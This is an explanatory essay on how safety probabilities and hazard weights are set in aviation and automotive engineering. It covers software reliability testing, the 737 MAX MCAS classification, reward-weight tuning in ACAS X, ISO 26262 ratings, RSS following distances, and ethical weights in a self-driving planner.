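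The next approach is to record how often a program fails after each repair, fit a curve, and extend it to predict the reliability of the final version. In one experiment, a program failed on 98% of inputs after the first repair and on 0.08% after the sixth. Butler and Finelli extended the curve and found that testers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target. Finding the last one would take about 340,000 years, even if the curve held at failure rates far below any the experimenters observed.

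Another option is to have separate teams write several versions of the program and use the output that the majority produce. Suppose each of three versions fails on one run in a million, and the program runs once a second. If the versions fail independently, two of them fail together about once in 100 million hours. Without that assumption, the probability of such a failure in an hour could be anywhere from zero to about 1%.

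A test long enough to prove independence is as impractical as testing the whole system. Butler and Finelli describe two versions of a program that each fail once in 100,000 hours. If the versions were independent, they would fail together once in 10 billion hours. If they instead failed together once in 10 million hours, a century of testing would probably show no joint failure. Knight and Leveson gave a million test inputs to 27 separately written versions of one program and found far more joint failures than independence would predict. People find the same parts of a problem hard, so separate teams can make similar mistakes.

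Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini of City University in London reached a similar conclusion in 1993 by asking how confident an observer can be in a program after a test without failures. If the observer starts with no particular view about the failure rate, a program that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has about an even chance of surviving the next 1,000. Its chance of surviving the next billion is about one in a million. An observer can be more confident only if they had strong reasons for confidence before the test. Littlewood and Strigini looked for such reasons in good development methods, experience with similar programs and formal proofs, and found that none could support a figure as low as one in a billion. In *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, Littlewood calls the levels of reliability that can be justified scientifically "relatively modest".

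There are exceptions, because the testing time needed depends on how often the software has to act. If a program receives one input a month and testers can check its response to each input in a tenth of a second, testing would take only 16 days by Butler and Finelli's calculation. This exception doesn't cover flight-control programs, which handle ten or more inputs a second. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, also argues that engineers can put a figure on software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all. Ashmore worries that if standards never require a figure, developers who could produce one will miss chances to reduce risk.

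The FAA accepts that exhaustive testing of complex systems may be impossible, so it lets developers rely instead on "development assurance", a set of checks on requirements, design and code that become stricter as the possible consequences worsen. These checks are meant to find mistakes, but they don't produce a failure probability that an engineer could enter in a fault tree. The billion-hour calculation therefore works best for random hardware failures.

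### The limit as an aid to judgement

The FAA's circular describes the probability ranges as aids to engineering judgement, and the FAA doesn't treat the figure as a measurement of safety. An aircraft can meet the number and still fail the requirement if experience shows that the failure occurs. The FAA also says the values aren't accident-rate goals. It has kept them because aircraft designed to meet both the numbers and the other rules have had an acceptable record in service.

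The most important of those other rules is the ban on single-point failures. No single failure may cause a catastrophe, however improbable it is. If one bolt holds on a control surface, the designer can't justify it by calculating that the bolt will break once in 10 billion hours. The FAA allows a few exceptions. Engineers may disregard a failure so implausible that any experienced person would dismiss it, but they may not use probabilities to make that decision. The FAA may also accept a single failure that would be catastrophic only in extremely rare weather or operating conditions, and separate rules cover some failures, such as an engine that breaks apart and throws out debris. (The ban disappeared by accident from the general regulation in 1970. Manufacturers went on following it, and the FAA restored it in 2024.)

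This answers part of the criticism well. The ban protects against a badly wrong failure rate for any single part, which is where a calculated figure would be most dangerous. It also covers dependence, since the FAA counts several failures as one if the designer can't show that they are independent. But someone still has to judge whether the evidence of independence is good enough, and the ban applies only to failures already classified as catastrophic.

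That classification often depends on what the pilots would do. The FAA considers it infeasible to put a probability on crew error. If the warning is recognizable and the response doesn't overload the crew, an engineer may assume that the pilots will respond correctly, which amounts to setting the probability of pilot error to zero in the calculation.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

The Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) was software on the Boeing 737 MAX that pushed the aircraft's nose down by moving the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail. It acted when a sensor indicated that the nose was too high relative to the oncoming air. The aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one on each flight.

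Boeing classified an unintended activation of MCAS as major in normal flight and hazardous in extreme manoeuvres. The limit for a major failure condition is one in 100,000 flight hours, 10,000 times looser than for a catastrophic one, and the ban on single-point failures doesn't apply. So a design that depended on one sensor was acceptable. A catastrophic classification would have ruled it out, however reliable the sensor was.

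Boeing based the classification on the assumption that pilots would notice the movement and start to respond within about three seconds, pull back on the control column, and correct the stabilizer with the switches on the column. If the movement continued, they would follow a memorized procedure and cut off the stabilizer's electric motor. This assumption was consistent with industry guidance and what the FAA accepted.

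The US National Transportation Safety Board found in 2019 that Boeing's simulator tests had reproduced the movement of the stabilizer but not the false sensor reading that would cause it. A false reading would also set off alerts about airspeed and altitude and a stall warning that shakes the control column. The test pilots therefore had a clearer problem than the airline pilots later did. A US House committee reported in 2020 that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator in 2012 and had found the result catastrophic.

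In October 2018, Lion Air Flight 610 crashed off Indonesia and killed 189 people. In March 2019, Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed and killed 157. On both flights, a false reading from one sensor made MCAS push the nose down repeatedly. The same fault had occurred on the Lion Air aircraft's previous flight, when the crew kept control with help from a third pilot who happened to be in the cockpit.

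Meeting the limit depended heavily on the pilots, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose the sensor gives a false reading once in 100,000 hours, the most that the major class allows. To keep crashes within one in a billion hours, crews must fail to recover no more than one time in 10,000. Two of the three crews on these flights didn't recover. If the true failure rate were one in 10,000, the chance of two or more failures in three attempts would be about three in 100 million. That is enough to reject the assumed rate, although three flights are far too few to estimate the real one.

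Indonesia's investigators concluded in 2019 that Boeing had considered a single sensor adequate because of assumptions about pilots that were consistent with industry guidelines but turned out to be incorrect. An international panel of regulators found that the documents Boeing gave the FAA had not presented MCAS as one complete function, which made its effects harder to assess. In 2022, Ethiopia's investigators attributed the second crash to MCAS and the false sensor reading. The NTSB agreed that MCAS was a cause, but objected that the report should also have said the crew could have recovered by following the procedures available at the time. Even if the NTSB is right, that doesn't justify Boeing's classification, which required crews to recover almost every time.

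After the first of the two crashes, the FAA calculated that without a fix to MCAS there could be about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. It told pilots how to respond and let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. The redesigned MCAS compares both sensors and does not activate if they disagree.

In 2020, Congress instructed the FAA to have manufacturers document failure modes and pilot response times more clearly. The FAA followed that instruction in its 2024 circular and asked engineers to consider what happens if the crew responds late or not at all. It still didn't ask them for the probability that the crew will fail to respond.

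## Cost weights in the ACAS X aircraft collision avoidance system

A collision avoidance system warns pilots when another aircraft is about to come dangerously close and tells them to climb, descend or level off. Large airliners must carry the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which follows rules engineers wrote by hand. The FAA began formal research on its intended successor, the Airborne Collision Avoidance System X (ACAS X), in 2009. MIT's Lincoln Laboratory built ACAS X around a Markov decision process, and a few hazard weights determine how readily the system alerts pilots.

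The designers need weights because preventing collisions conflicts with avoiding unnecessary alerts. In *ACAS X* (Rosenkrans, 2014), the FAA contractor Michael Castle explains that a system that alerted pilots constantly could in theory keep every aircraft apart. But pilots would soon stop trusting it, and more than 80% of TCAS alerts already concern aircraft that are safely separated on purpose.

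Accident records are too sparse to show where the balance should lie. *The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System* (Kuchar and Drumm, 2007) gives a rate for jet airliners of one mid-air collision per 100 million flight hours. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) gives one per 650 million, or about one every nine years at today's traffic. Designers therefore count near mid-air collisions ("near collisions" from here on), mostly in simulations. In a near collision, two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically.

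### From a decision process to a table

*Robust Airborne Collision Avoidance through Dynamic Programming* (Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos, 2011) describes the prototype. Its simplest version represents an encounter by five quantities: the height difference between the aircraft, the vertical speed of each, the time until they are closest horizontally, and the current advisory, including how long the pilot will take to respond. Rounding these to a grid, with steps of 100 feet in height and 250 feet per minute in vertical speed, gives 8.7 million states. The actions are the advisories, such as "climb at 1,500 feet per minute", and "clear of conflict", which means no advisory.

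A method called dynamic programming then works backwards from the moment of closest approach. At that moment, a state costs 1 if the aircraft are within 100 feet vertically and 0 if they aren't. For each state one second earlier, the program evaluates every available advisory. It multiplies the cost of each possible next state by its probability, adds the results, and adds any cost assigned to the advisory itself. The lowest total becomes the cost of that earlier state, and the program moves back another second. Once it has covered the 40 seconds before closest approach, it has calculated an expected cost for every advisory in every state. The calculation took less than a minute.

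In flight, the system estimates the state once a second, looks up the expected cost of each option and issues the advisory with the lowest. At one point in a simulated encounter, the expected cost was 0.012 for "descend", 0.013 for no advisory and 0.020 for "climb", so the prototype issued "descend". Most of the 0.012 was a fixed cost of 0.01 for alerting. The expected cost of no advisory was nearly as high because the prototype would probably have had to alert a little later.

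### Where the numbers came from

Castle showed these weights to a safety forum in Brussels, in *Airborne Collision Avoidance System X (ACAS X) Overview* (Castle, 2014).

| Event | Weight |
|---|---|
| Near mid-air collision | −1 |
| Alert | −0.01 |
| Reversal, such as from "climb" to "descend" | −0.01 |
| Strengthening, such as to a faster climb | −0.009 |
| Clear of conflict | +0.0001 |

The prototype's weights match those that Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos had published three years earlier, with the signs reversed because the earlier report lists costs rather than rewards. The prototype received the clear-of-conflict reward for every second without an advisory, so that it would end an alert once the danger had passed. Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos write that they chose the costs "somewhat arbitrarily". They gave an alert a much lower cost than a near collision, and a strengthening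 a slightly lower cost than a reversal because the manoeuvre is less severe. Later in the same report they cut the alert cost to 0.001 for one set of simulations and the clear-of-conflict reward to 0.000001 for another.

The probabilities in the table came from assumptions too. The model assumes that each aircraft accelerates up or down at random, with a standard deviation of 3 feet per second squared, unless its pilot is following an advisory. The designers didn't take this figure from radar data, though they remark that it could be obtained that way. They first adopted TCAS's assumption that the pilot starts to respond exactly five seconds after the first advisory, with an acceleration of 0.25 g.

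The designers used measured data when they tested the table. They generated encounters from a statistical model of how aircraft move near one another. Lincoln Laboratory had fitted this model to nine months of radar recordings from much of the continental United States. The test was fairly demanding because the simulated aircraft didn't move the way the designers had assumed when they built the table.

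### Trading alerts against collisions

With these weights, a hundred alerts count as much as one near collision, so an alert is worthwhile only if it lowers the probability of a near collision by more than one percentage point. The reward for silence raises that threshold a little. A 20-second advisory loses 0.002 in reward, so it has to lower the probability by more than 1.2 points.

This ratio looks wrong as a statement of what people want. Katz and colleagues report an estimate that fewer than one in ten near collisions is an actual collision. If the fraction were one in ten, the weights would make a mid-air collision only as bad as 1,000 alerts, which a regulator would be unlikely to defend. The weights are easier to defend as settings that produce acceptable behaviour, and designers have to judge them by that behaviour.

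The table shows how results from the radar-based encounters change with the alert weight. The robust versions were designed for the worst of three assumptions about how much aircraft accelerate.

| System | Weight on an alert | Near collisions per 10,000 encounters | Encounters with an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| TCAS | None | 113 | 92.9% |
| Standard prototype | 0.01 | 8.75 | 93.2% |
| Robust prototype | 0.01 | 2.95 | 96.3% |
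| Robust prototype | 0.1 | 29 | 83.1% |

The rates are high because the simulated aircraft are already on course to pass close to each other. Multiplying the alert weight by ten made near collisions about ten times as frequent and removed about one alert in seven. That is one extra near collision for every 51 alerts avoided. The version with the higher weight still had about a quarter as many near collisions as TCAS, and fewer alerts. So in these simulations, a system with a badly chosen weight could still be better than TCAS.

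Weights can also produce unintended behaviour. Von Essen and Giannakopoulou (2014), in *Analyzing the Next Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, rebuilt the prototype from the published report and searched for odd advice. In one encounter, the system told the pilot to climb, cancelled the advisory, and a second later told the pilot to descend. They suspect that the weights encourage this, because the penalty for a direct reversal is 0.01, while the penalty for cancelling and then alerting again is 0.01 minus the reward of 0.0001.

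In another case, the two aircraft were level at almost the same height and seconds from a collision, but the prototype issued no advisory. The pilot would probably have been too slow to prevent the collision, so an alert would have added to the cost with little benefit. Von Essen and Giannakopoulou point out that "clear of conflict" could mislead a pilot in that position. The probability of reaching such a situation was at most 0.3% from any starting point.

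### Nine rounds of tuning

*Optimizing the Next Generation Collision Avoidance System* (Holland, Kochenderfer and Olson, 2013) reports that Lincoln Laboratory spent fifteen months adjusting the weights. In each of nine rounds, engineers computed a new table and simulated millions of encounters from the radar-based model. They also replayed more than 100,000 real encounters that had triggered TCAS alerts around 21 busy airports. Then they listed what they disliked in the results and changed the weights that seemed responsible. The aim was to match or beat TCAS on every measure.

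In the first round, the new table reversed its advice nearly five times as often as TCAS. In one encounter it did so ten times in 21 seconds and still failed to keep the aircraft apart. The engineers raised the cost of a reversal and made the cost of a second one infinite, which banned second reversals. The early tables also issued more of the disruptive climb and descend advisories than TCAS did. To reduce these, the engineers raised the general cost of an alert and added a cost that grew with the difference between the aircraft's current vertical speed and the advised one.

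Holland and colleagues measured safety by the risk ratio, the probability of a near collision with the system divided by the probability without it. The ratio was 1.48% for the final table and 3.60% for TCAS, so for every 10,000 near collisions that would happen with no system, 148 would happen with ACAS X and 360 with TCAS. ACAS X itself would cause about 81 of the 148, by moving aircraft that would otherwise have passed safely. All nine versions were substantially safer than TCAS on this measure, so the tuning described in the paper mainly concerned which alerts pilots and controllers would accept.

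The reduction in alerts is less certain than the reduction in risk. Holland and colleagues give it as 50% in one place and 59% in another. Castle's slides show only 30% fewer alerts than TCAS for run 9, the version used in the 2013 flight test, but that figure comes from a set of encounters that included military and formation flights. The final table strengthened its advisories 6% more often than TCAS, so it missed the aim of doing at least as well as TCAS on every measure. Holland and colleagues explain that ACAS X starts with the mildest advisory that seems safe and strengthens it if necessary.

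By 2014 the engineers had automated part of the tuning. Castle describes a program that tried a new set of weights about every 20 minutes, spending five minutes computing the table and the rest simulating encounters. It used a statistical approximation of earlier results to choose which weights to try next. Once a week, analysts looked at the best tables and changed the formula the program used to score them. The analysts no longer had to guess how much weight to give an alert, but they still had to decide how many extra alerts a given gain in safety was worth.

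### When the pilot responds late

All these results depend on how quickly pilots act on the advice. Pilots may also not follow it, as in the 2002 collision over Überlingen, Germany. TCAS told one crew to climb and the other to descend, but the first crew descended because an air traffic controller had told them to. *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos, 2012) says TCAS could have prevented the collision by detecting this and telling the other crew to climb. Engineers later changed the rules to cover that situation.

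ACAS X's designers tried replacing the fixed five-second delay with a random one. In this model, a pilot who hasn't responded to a first advisory does so with probability one in six each second, which gives an average delay of five seconds. About 16% of pilots haven't responded after 10 seconds, and 2.6% haven't after 20.

Von Essen and Giannakopoulou used a similar model to find out how much of the remaining risk was due to slow pilots. They wrote the question as a PCTL formula, like the one for the delivery drone, and calculated the probability of a near collision from every starting position 40 seconds before closest approach. The highest was 6.92 in 10,000. When they kept the same table and weights but assumed that the pilot always responded immediately, the highest probability fell to 2.30 in 100 million, about 30,000 times lower.

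Both figures are calculated for a hypothetical pilot. They show that nearly all the risk in this model comes from delay, so the result depends heavily on how often very long delays occur, which is the hardest part of the pilot model to measure. If the probability of responding were one in five per second instead of one in six, the average delay would fall only from five seconds to four, but the share of pilots who hadn't responded after 20 seconds would fall by more than half, from 2.6% to 1.2%.

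The near collisions that remained with an immediate response required unlucky timing by the other aircraft. In one of the most likely, the other aircraft began to climb faster, bringing the two to almost the same height. ACAS X told its pilot to descend just as the other aircraft's climb began to slow, and the two ended up 100 feet apart.

The pilot model also affects which advice is best. Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos compared two models of a pilot who is already descending when the advice changes to "climb". The pilot usually stops following any advisory for a while in the first model and usually keeps descending in the second. With the same cost weights, the second model produced a table that reversed its advice in a wider range of situations, to give the pilot more time to react.

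Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos cite radar recordings showing that pilots vary widely in how soon and how strongly they respond, rather than responding in the fixed way assumed. In *Collision Avoidance System Optimization with Probabilistic Pilot Response Models*, Chryssanthacopoulos and Kochenderfer warn that a system designed around the fixed response can be less safe when pilots respond differently. According to Katz and colleagues, TCAS cuts the risk of a collision by a factor of about 62 if both aircraft have it and both crews respond, but by a factor of only about 8 if just one aircraft has it.

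### The same weights on a finer grid

Von Essen and Giannakopoulou also tested whether the weights had the same effect in a more precise model. They recomputed the table with the same weights on finer grids, starting with half the original spacing. The new tables gave significantly fewer alerts and significantly more near collisions, although the researchers had expected fewer near collisions.

The program had minimized the total expected cost under the weights it was given. On a finer grid it could identify more precisely which alerts added more to that cost than they removed, and it dropped them. This lowered the total expected cost but increased near collisions. The problem had probably been less visible on the coarse grid because the calculated risk there was too high. When von Essen and Giannakopoulou evaluated the original table on finer and finer grids, its calculated probability of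 a near collision kept falling. An exaggerated risk makes an alert look more worthwhile, so an alert weight that gives good results on the coarse grid may be too high on a fine one.

A weight chosen by watching how a system behaves in a model is specific to that model, so the designers have to tune it again if they improve the model.

### Solving for the weights

Von Essen and Giannakopoulou propose that designers state the performance they want and let a program find weights that achieve it. As an invented example with two goals, suppose the program already has two tables. Table A alerts in 50% of encounters and allows 12 near collisions per 10,000. Table B alerts in 80% and allows 2. The designers want alerts in at most 65% of encounters and at most 6 near collisions per 10,000.

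The program first finds the alert weight at which A and B have the same total cost. B has 0.001 fewer near collisions and 0.3 more alerts per encounter, so the weight is 0.001 divided by 0.3, or 1/300. It then computes the best table for that weight. Suppose this is a new table, C, which alerts in 60% of encounters and allows 5 near collisions per 10,000.

| Table | Encounters with an alert | Near collisions per 10,000 | Total cost with an alert weight of 1/300 |
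|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 12 | 0.00287 |
| B | 80% | 2 | 0.00287 |
| C | 60% | 5 | 0.00250 |

Table C meets both targets, so the search can stop, and the resulting weight is 1/300. If C had missed a target, the program would have repeated the step between C and A or between C and B.

The same calculation can prove that a set of targets is impossible to meet. Suppose the designers had asked for at most 55% and at most 3 per 10,000. Any table that met both targets would have a total cost of at most 0.00213. The lowest possible total for this weight is C's, 0.00250, so no such table exists. The designers would have to relax a target or change something else, such as the set of advisories.

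In theory the search can take an extremely long time, but von Essen and Giannakopoulou needed little more than 100 trial weightings for the real problem, which has five goals. They used the original table's performance as their targets. With half the original grid spacing, they found a table that had 14% fewer near collisions and did at least as well on everything else. When they evaluated both tables on a much finer grid, the new one had 20% fewer near collisions but slightly more alerts, 63.1% against 62.5%. The new table therefore no longer met every target in the more accurate model, and von Essen and Giannakopoulou advise making the final comparison by simulation, which needs no grid.

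Someone still has to choose the targets, and several tables may meet them. Von Essen and Giannakopoulou chose the table with the fewest near collisions. The advantage of this approach is that a pilots' union or a regulator can discuss a target such as "no more alerts than TCAS" and check it against records of real flights, whereas hardly anyone could say whether the weight on an alert should be 0.01 or 0.003. Another approach is to infer weights from the choices people make, which Katz and colleagues mention as a way to find out what balance regulators, manufacturers and pilots want.

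### Independent simulations

In *Stochastic Dynamic Agent-based Modelling for Evaluation of ACAS and DAA Systems*, Sybert Stroeve of the Royal Netherlands Aerospace Centre compared TCAS II, the system now in service, with ACAS Xa, the version of ACAS X meant to replace it. The comparison used four sets of 50,000 simulated encounters between two aircraft carrying the same system. The simulations included instrument errors and some pilots who responded late, weakly or not at all.

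Pilot performance usually affected the probability of a near collision more than any other factor, and much more than the choice between TCAS II and ACAS Xa. Still, with standard pilots and perfect sensors, ACAS Xa did considerably better than TCAS II in most of the encounters where aircraft turned or changed their vertical speed. The size of the pilot effect varied greatly with the pilot model, so a safety figure for either system means little without a description of the pilots.

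The rate at which pilots comply with advisories doesn't fully describe their behavior, because responding slowly can be more dangerous than not responding. In one encounter with ACAS Xa, the aircraft passed 659 feet apart vertically if both pilots responded normally and 450 feet apart if one of them ignored the advisories, but they nearly collided if that pilot responded slowly. The slow pilot began to follow the first advisory just as ACAS Xa reversed it, and by then the other aircraft had started to climb in response to a reversal of its own advisory.

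Stroeve also found a possible side effect of the tuning. Safety studies have usually simulated an encounter with perfect altimeters and then added a random error to the final height difference. Stroeve included the errors from the start, so that they could change the advisories. In encounters with horizontal turns only, this raised the estimated probability of a near collision by 63% for ACAS Xa and by 5.6% for TCAS II. The increases were also larger for ACAS Xa in the two sets of encounters with changes in vertical speed. Stroeve suggests that engineers may have tuned ACAS Xa on simulations that added the error only at the end, which would make its advice better suited to those simulations than to real altimeters. Stroeve's simulations can't confirm this, but the possibility is a good reason to evaluate a system for approval with different models from those used to tune it.

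Outsiders can't easily check the weights. Stroeve notes that the published standard for ACAS Xa sets out 362 algorithms over 489 pages but omits the decision process and the reward function, which contains the weights. The standards body RTCA distributes the finished tables separately. A reviewer can therefore test what the system advises, but can't learn from the standard how much a near collision counts against an alert or how quickly the designers expected pilots to respond. The TCAS standard, by contrast, contains all the rules and their parameters. However, Katz and colleagues say that other organizations often evaluate a new system independently and that the standards committees discuss the results before approving it.

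### Status

The first standard for ACAS Xa appeared in 2018 and was revised in 2023. The FAA has since issued the technical order that lets manufacturers build it, and ACAS Xa has flown in a nine-month trial across the United States. That trial led to changes in its traffic warnings and how it tracks other aircraft. But as of late 2025, TCAS was still the mandated system, and Katz and colleagues expected it to remain in use well after ACAS X arrives. The two systems have to work together, so when both aircraft in an encounter have one, one system chooses first and sends the other a message such as "do not climb".

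In January 2025, a regional jet and an army helicopter collided over Washington, DC, the first mid-air collision involving a jet airliner anywhere in nine years. Katz and colleagues say TCAS worked as intended, and they see the accident as a reason to extend collision avoidance to helicopters with ACAS Xr, another version of ACAS X. A helicopter or a drone can't always climb as fast as an airliner, so each version for a new kind of aircraft needs its own table, and the designers have to tune the weights again.

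## Crash probabilities and injury weights for self-driving cars

Mid-air collisions are too rare for anyone to choose a weight by counting them, but cars crash often enough that analysts can compare a self-driving fleet with human drivers after tens of millions of miles, at least for crashes with any injury. Until a fleet has driven that far, its developers have to rely on engineers' ratings, assumptions about how hard other cars brake, and estimates of how badly a collision would hurt someone.

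### Rating hazards under ISO 26262

ISO 26262 is the international standard for failures in a car's electronics and software. For each hazardous event, such as brakes that come on by themselves, engineers choose a class each for severity, exposure and controllability.

| Rating | Lowest class that counts | Highest class |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | S1: light or moderate injuries | S3: life-threatening or fatal injuries |
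| Exposure | E1: most drivers meet the situation less than once a year | E4: it arises on almost every drive |
| Controllability | C1: at least 99% of drivers or other people can avoid the harm | C3: fewer than 90% can |

A table in the standard turns the three classes into an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), and its results match adding up the class numbers. A total of 10 gives D, the strictest level, 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A. Any lower total gives QM, for "quality management", for which the standard adds no requirements. An event rated S3, E4 and C2 totals 9, so its level is C.

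Under ISO 26262, unlike under the FAA's rules, engineers estimate a rough probability that people will fail to avoid the harm. The share of people who can't avoid it is at most 1% in class C1 and at most 10% in C2. The exposure classes are also very roughly a factor of ten apart, so one level represents roughly a tenfold difference in risk.

Khastgir, Birrell and colleagues (2017) point out in *Towards Increased Reliability by Objectification of Hazard Analysis and Risk Assessment* that the standard doesn't explain how to decide between 90% and 99%. They add that higher levels require more expensive development, which gives companies a reason to prefer low ratings.

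In a study of how far experts agree, 12 engineers assessed a driverless pod with a top speed of 25 km/h and no steering wheel or pedals. Eight were specialists who had taken part in international committee discussions of the standard. Working in three groups of four, the engineers rated two events: the pod driving into a pedestrian or cyclist, and the pod braking when it shouldn't.

In the first round, the three groups rated the collision A, B and C, and rated the braking QM, A and B. After some engineers changed groups, two groups rated the collision C and the third rated it QM, three levels lower. If each level represents a tenfold difference in risk, the third group judged the risk to be a thousand times smaller than the other two did.

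Khastgir and colleagues then gave the groups rules for rating severity by the speeds involved, and controllability by factors such as the distance and time to a collision. Even so, no two of the three groups gave the same event the same level. After another reshuffle, all three gave unintended braking level A, but they disagreed about its severity, so differences in their other ratings must have offset this. The researchers had written no rules for exposure because they expected everyone to choose the highest class, but for the collision, exposure ratings varied more than those for severity or controllability.

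Three groups and one unusual vehicle are too few to show how much experts typically disagree. The pod was also a hard case because the standard assumes a driver who can take over. Without one, controllability depends on pedestrians and other traffic, a problem the pod shares with every driverless car.

### A formula for the following distance

A car can also crash when all its parts work, because it drives too close to other vehicles. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) sets out rules for such driving decisions, called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). All three researchers worked at Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance systems.

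The rule for following another car assumes the worst behaviour within stated bounds. The front car suddenly brakes as hard as the rule allows for. The rear car speeds up during its response time, then brakes at a guaranteed minimum rate until it stops. The safe gap is

`d = v_r·ρ + ½·a·ρ² + (v_r + a·ρ)² / (2·b_r) − v_f² / (2·b_f)`

or zero if that comes out negative. Here `v_r` and `v_f` are the speeds of the rear and front cars, `ρ` is the response time, `a` is the rear car's acceleration during that time, `b_r` is its braking, and `b_f` is the hardest braking of the front car. The first two terms give the distance the rear car covers before it brakes. The third is its braking distance, and the last is the front car's.

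Suppose both cars drive at 20 m/s (72 km/h), with a response time of 0.5 seconds, an acceleration of 3 m/s², front braking of 8 m/s² and rear braking of 4 m/s². The gap is 10 + 0.4 + 57.8 − 25, or about 43 metres. Changing one assumption at a time gives these results:

| Change | Safe gap |
|---|---|
| None | 43 m |
| Rear car brakes at 6 m/s² instead of 4 | 24 m |
| Rear car doesn't speed up while responding | 35 m |
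| Front car brakes at 10 m/s² instead of 8 | 48 m |
| Response time is 1 second instead of 0.5 | 63 m |

If cars are 5 metres long and keep exactly the safe gap, a lane carries about 1,500 cars an hour when the rear car's braking is set at 4 m/s² and 2,500 when it is set at 6.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that a car that follows the rule never hits the car in front, and *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) uses a theorem prover, a program that checks proofs, to confirm that no collisions occur. The guarantee holds only if the rule's parameters match real conditions. If the front car brakes at 10 m/s² when the rule assumed 8, a car 43 metres behind that behaves as badly as the rule permits will hit it at about 23 km/h. If the designers assumed rear braking of 6 m/s² and worn tyres allow only 4, a car following at 24 metres can hit the car in front at 45 km/h.

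Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to choose the values, which they suggest could differ between robots and human drivers and between dry roads and ice. A self-driving car has no way to determine how hard the car ahead can brake, and if it allowed for unlimited braking, it would have to treat every moving car as if it were stationary. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) adds that RSS is meant to separate assertive driving from aggressive driving, a distinction that depends on what a particular society accepts. The front car's assumed maximum braking is therefore partly a policy choice about how often harder braking is tolerable.

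The factual part can come from recordings of everyday driving, and *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022) cites research that used such recordings to calibrate the model. But everyday driving contains little emergency braking. Suppose the car in front makes an emergency stop once in 1,000 hours, and one such stop in 100 is harder than 8 m/s². The assumption then fails once in 100,000 hours. Few of those failures would end in a crash, since the rear car will usually do better than the worst case, but we can't calculate the number from the proof.

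### Multiplying collision probability by harm

Other planners estimate the risk of each path they generate. *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp, 2022) describes one that generates many possible paths and uses a neural network to predict where other road users will go. For each path, it calculates the probability of a collision with each road user and multiplies that by the estimated harm, a number from 0 to 1.

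Harm here means the probability of an injury that doctors would grade as serious or worse. It depends mainly on how abruptly the collision changes a person's speed, which the planner calculates from the masses, speeds and angle. If a 1,500 kg car at 36 km/h hits a 75 kg pedestrian who is standing still, the pedestrian's speed changes by 34 km/h and the car's by less than 2 km/h. The harm is then

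`H = 1 / (1 + e^(c0 − c1·Δv − c_area))`

where `Δv` is the change in speed and `c_area` depends on which part of the vehicle is hit. Geisslinger and colleagues fitted the coefficients to a US government sample of crash records by logistic regression, a standard way to estimate the probability of a yes-or-no outcome. They fitted one curve for people inside vehicles and another for pedestrians and cyclists.

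Crash records also introduce errors. Geisslinger (2024), in *An Ethical and Risk-aware Framework for Motion Planning of Autonomous Vehicles*, a doctoral thesis on the same planner, reports that impacts on the driver's side looked worse than identical impacts on the passenger's side because the passenger seat is more often empty. Geisslinger corrected this by making the two sides symmetrical. The sample also comes from police reports, which miss many minor crashes, so the curve probably exaggerates the danger of gentle impacts.

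The harm scale also contains a hazard weight. Geisslinger and colleagues deliberately avoid judging whether death is worse than a lifelong disability. In practice, their scale gives a death and a broken thigh bone the same weight, because both are classed as at least serious.

### Ethical weights and who set them

Once the planner has a risk for each person, it has to compare paths that endanger different people. It scores each path with a weighted sum of three terms: the average risk, the differences between people's risks, and the greatest harm anyone could suffer, however unlikely. A fourth term gives less weight to a person's risk if that person caused it, for example by breaking a traffic rule. In 2022, Geisslinger and colleagues weighted the terms equally as an example and wrote that the final values should come from a social consensus.

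The thesis took the weights from an online survey. Each of its nine questions offered two options, like these:

| | Person 1 | Person 2 | Average risk | Difference in risk | Greatest harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Option A | 80% chance of harm 0.6 | Unharmed | 0.24 | 0.48 | 0.6 |
| Option B | 70% chance of harm 0.4 | 20% chance of harm 1.0 | 0.24 | 0.08 | 1.0 |

With equal weights, the two options tie. The survey's average weights were 0.53 for average risk, 0.12 for differences and 0.35 for the greatest harm. With those weights, the planner would choose A because its score is lower (0.39, compared with 0.49 for B).

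Those averages come from the 247 people left after Geisslinger removed anyone who had answered a question in under two seconds. Four in five were men, and most were young and German. Their weights on the greatest harm ranged over about 85 percentage points. Some set of weights could reproduce all nine answers for 81% of participants, compared with about 7% for random answers. The three principles therefore describe how most of these people chose, even if few of them had weights close to the average.

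The weights may also mean something different in the planner than in the survey. The planner raises the greatest harm to a power to make up for leaving out its probability, which is usually low, and the survey's arithmetic appears not to do this. The ACAS X weights had the same problem on a finer grid.

Geisslinger ran several versions of the planner through 2,000 simulated traffic scenarios and added up the harm from all the collisions.

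| What the planner minimizes | Total harm | Harm to pedestrians, cyclists and other vulnerable road users |
|---|---|---|
| Average risk only | 14.90 | 1.58 |
| Differences in risk only | 20.24 | 0.89 |
| Greatest possible harm only | 27.91 | 5.10 |
| All three, with the survey weights | 15.21 | 1.50 |
| The car's own risk only | 15.54 | 3.41 |
| No risk at all | 28.68 | 7.75 |

Replacing the selfish planner with the survey weights hardly changed total harm but more than halved the harm to vulnerable road users. The principle meant to protect whoever is worst off protected them poorly when used alone, probably because it avoids very unlikely severe collisions by accepting more likely ones. The survey weights gave nearly the same results as minimizing average risk, so a moderate error in the weights might not matter much.

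These results come from scenarios that were often made dangerous on purpose. Other road users followed fixed paths whatever the car did, so Geisslinger couldn't test the responsibility term.

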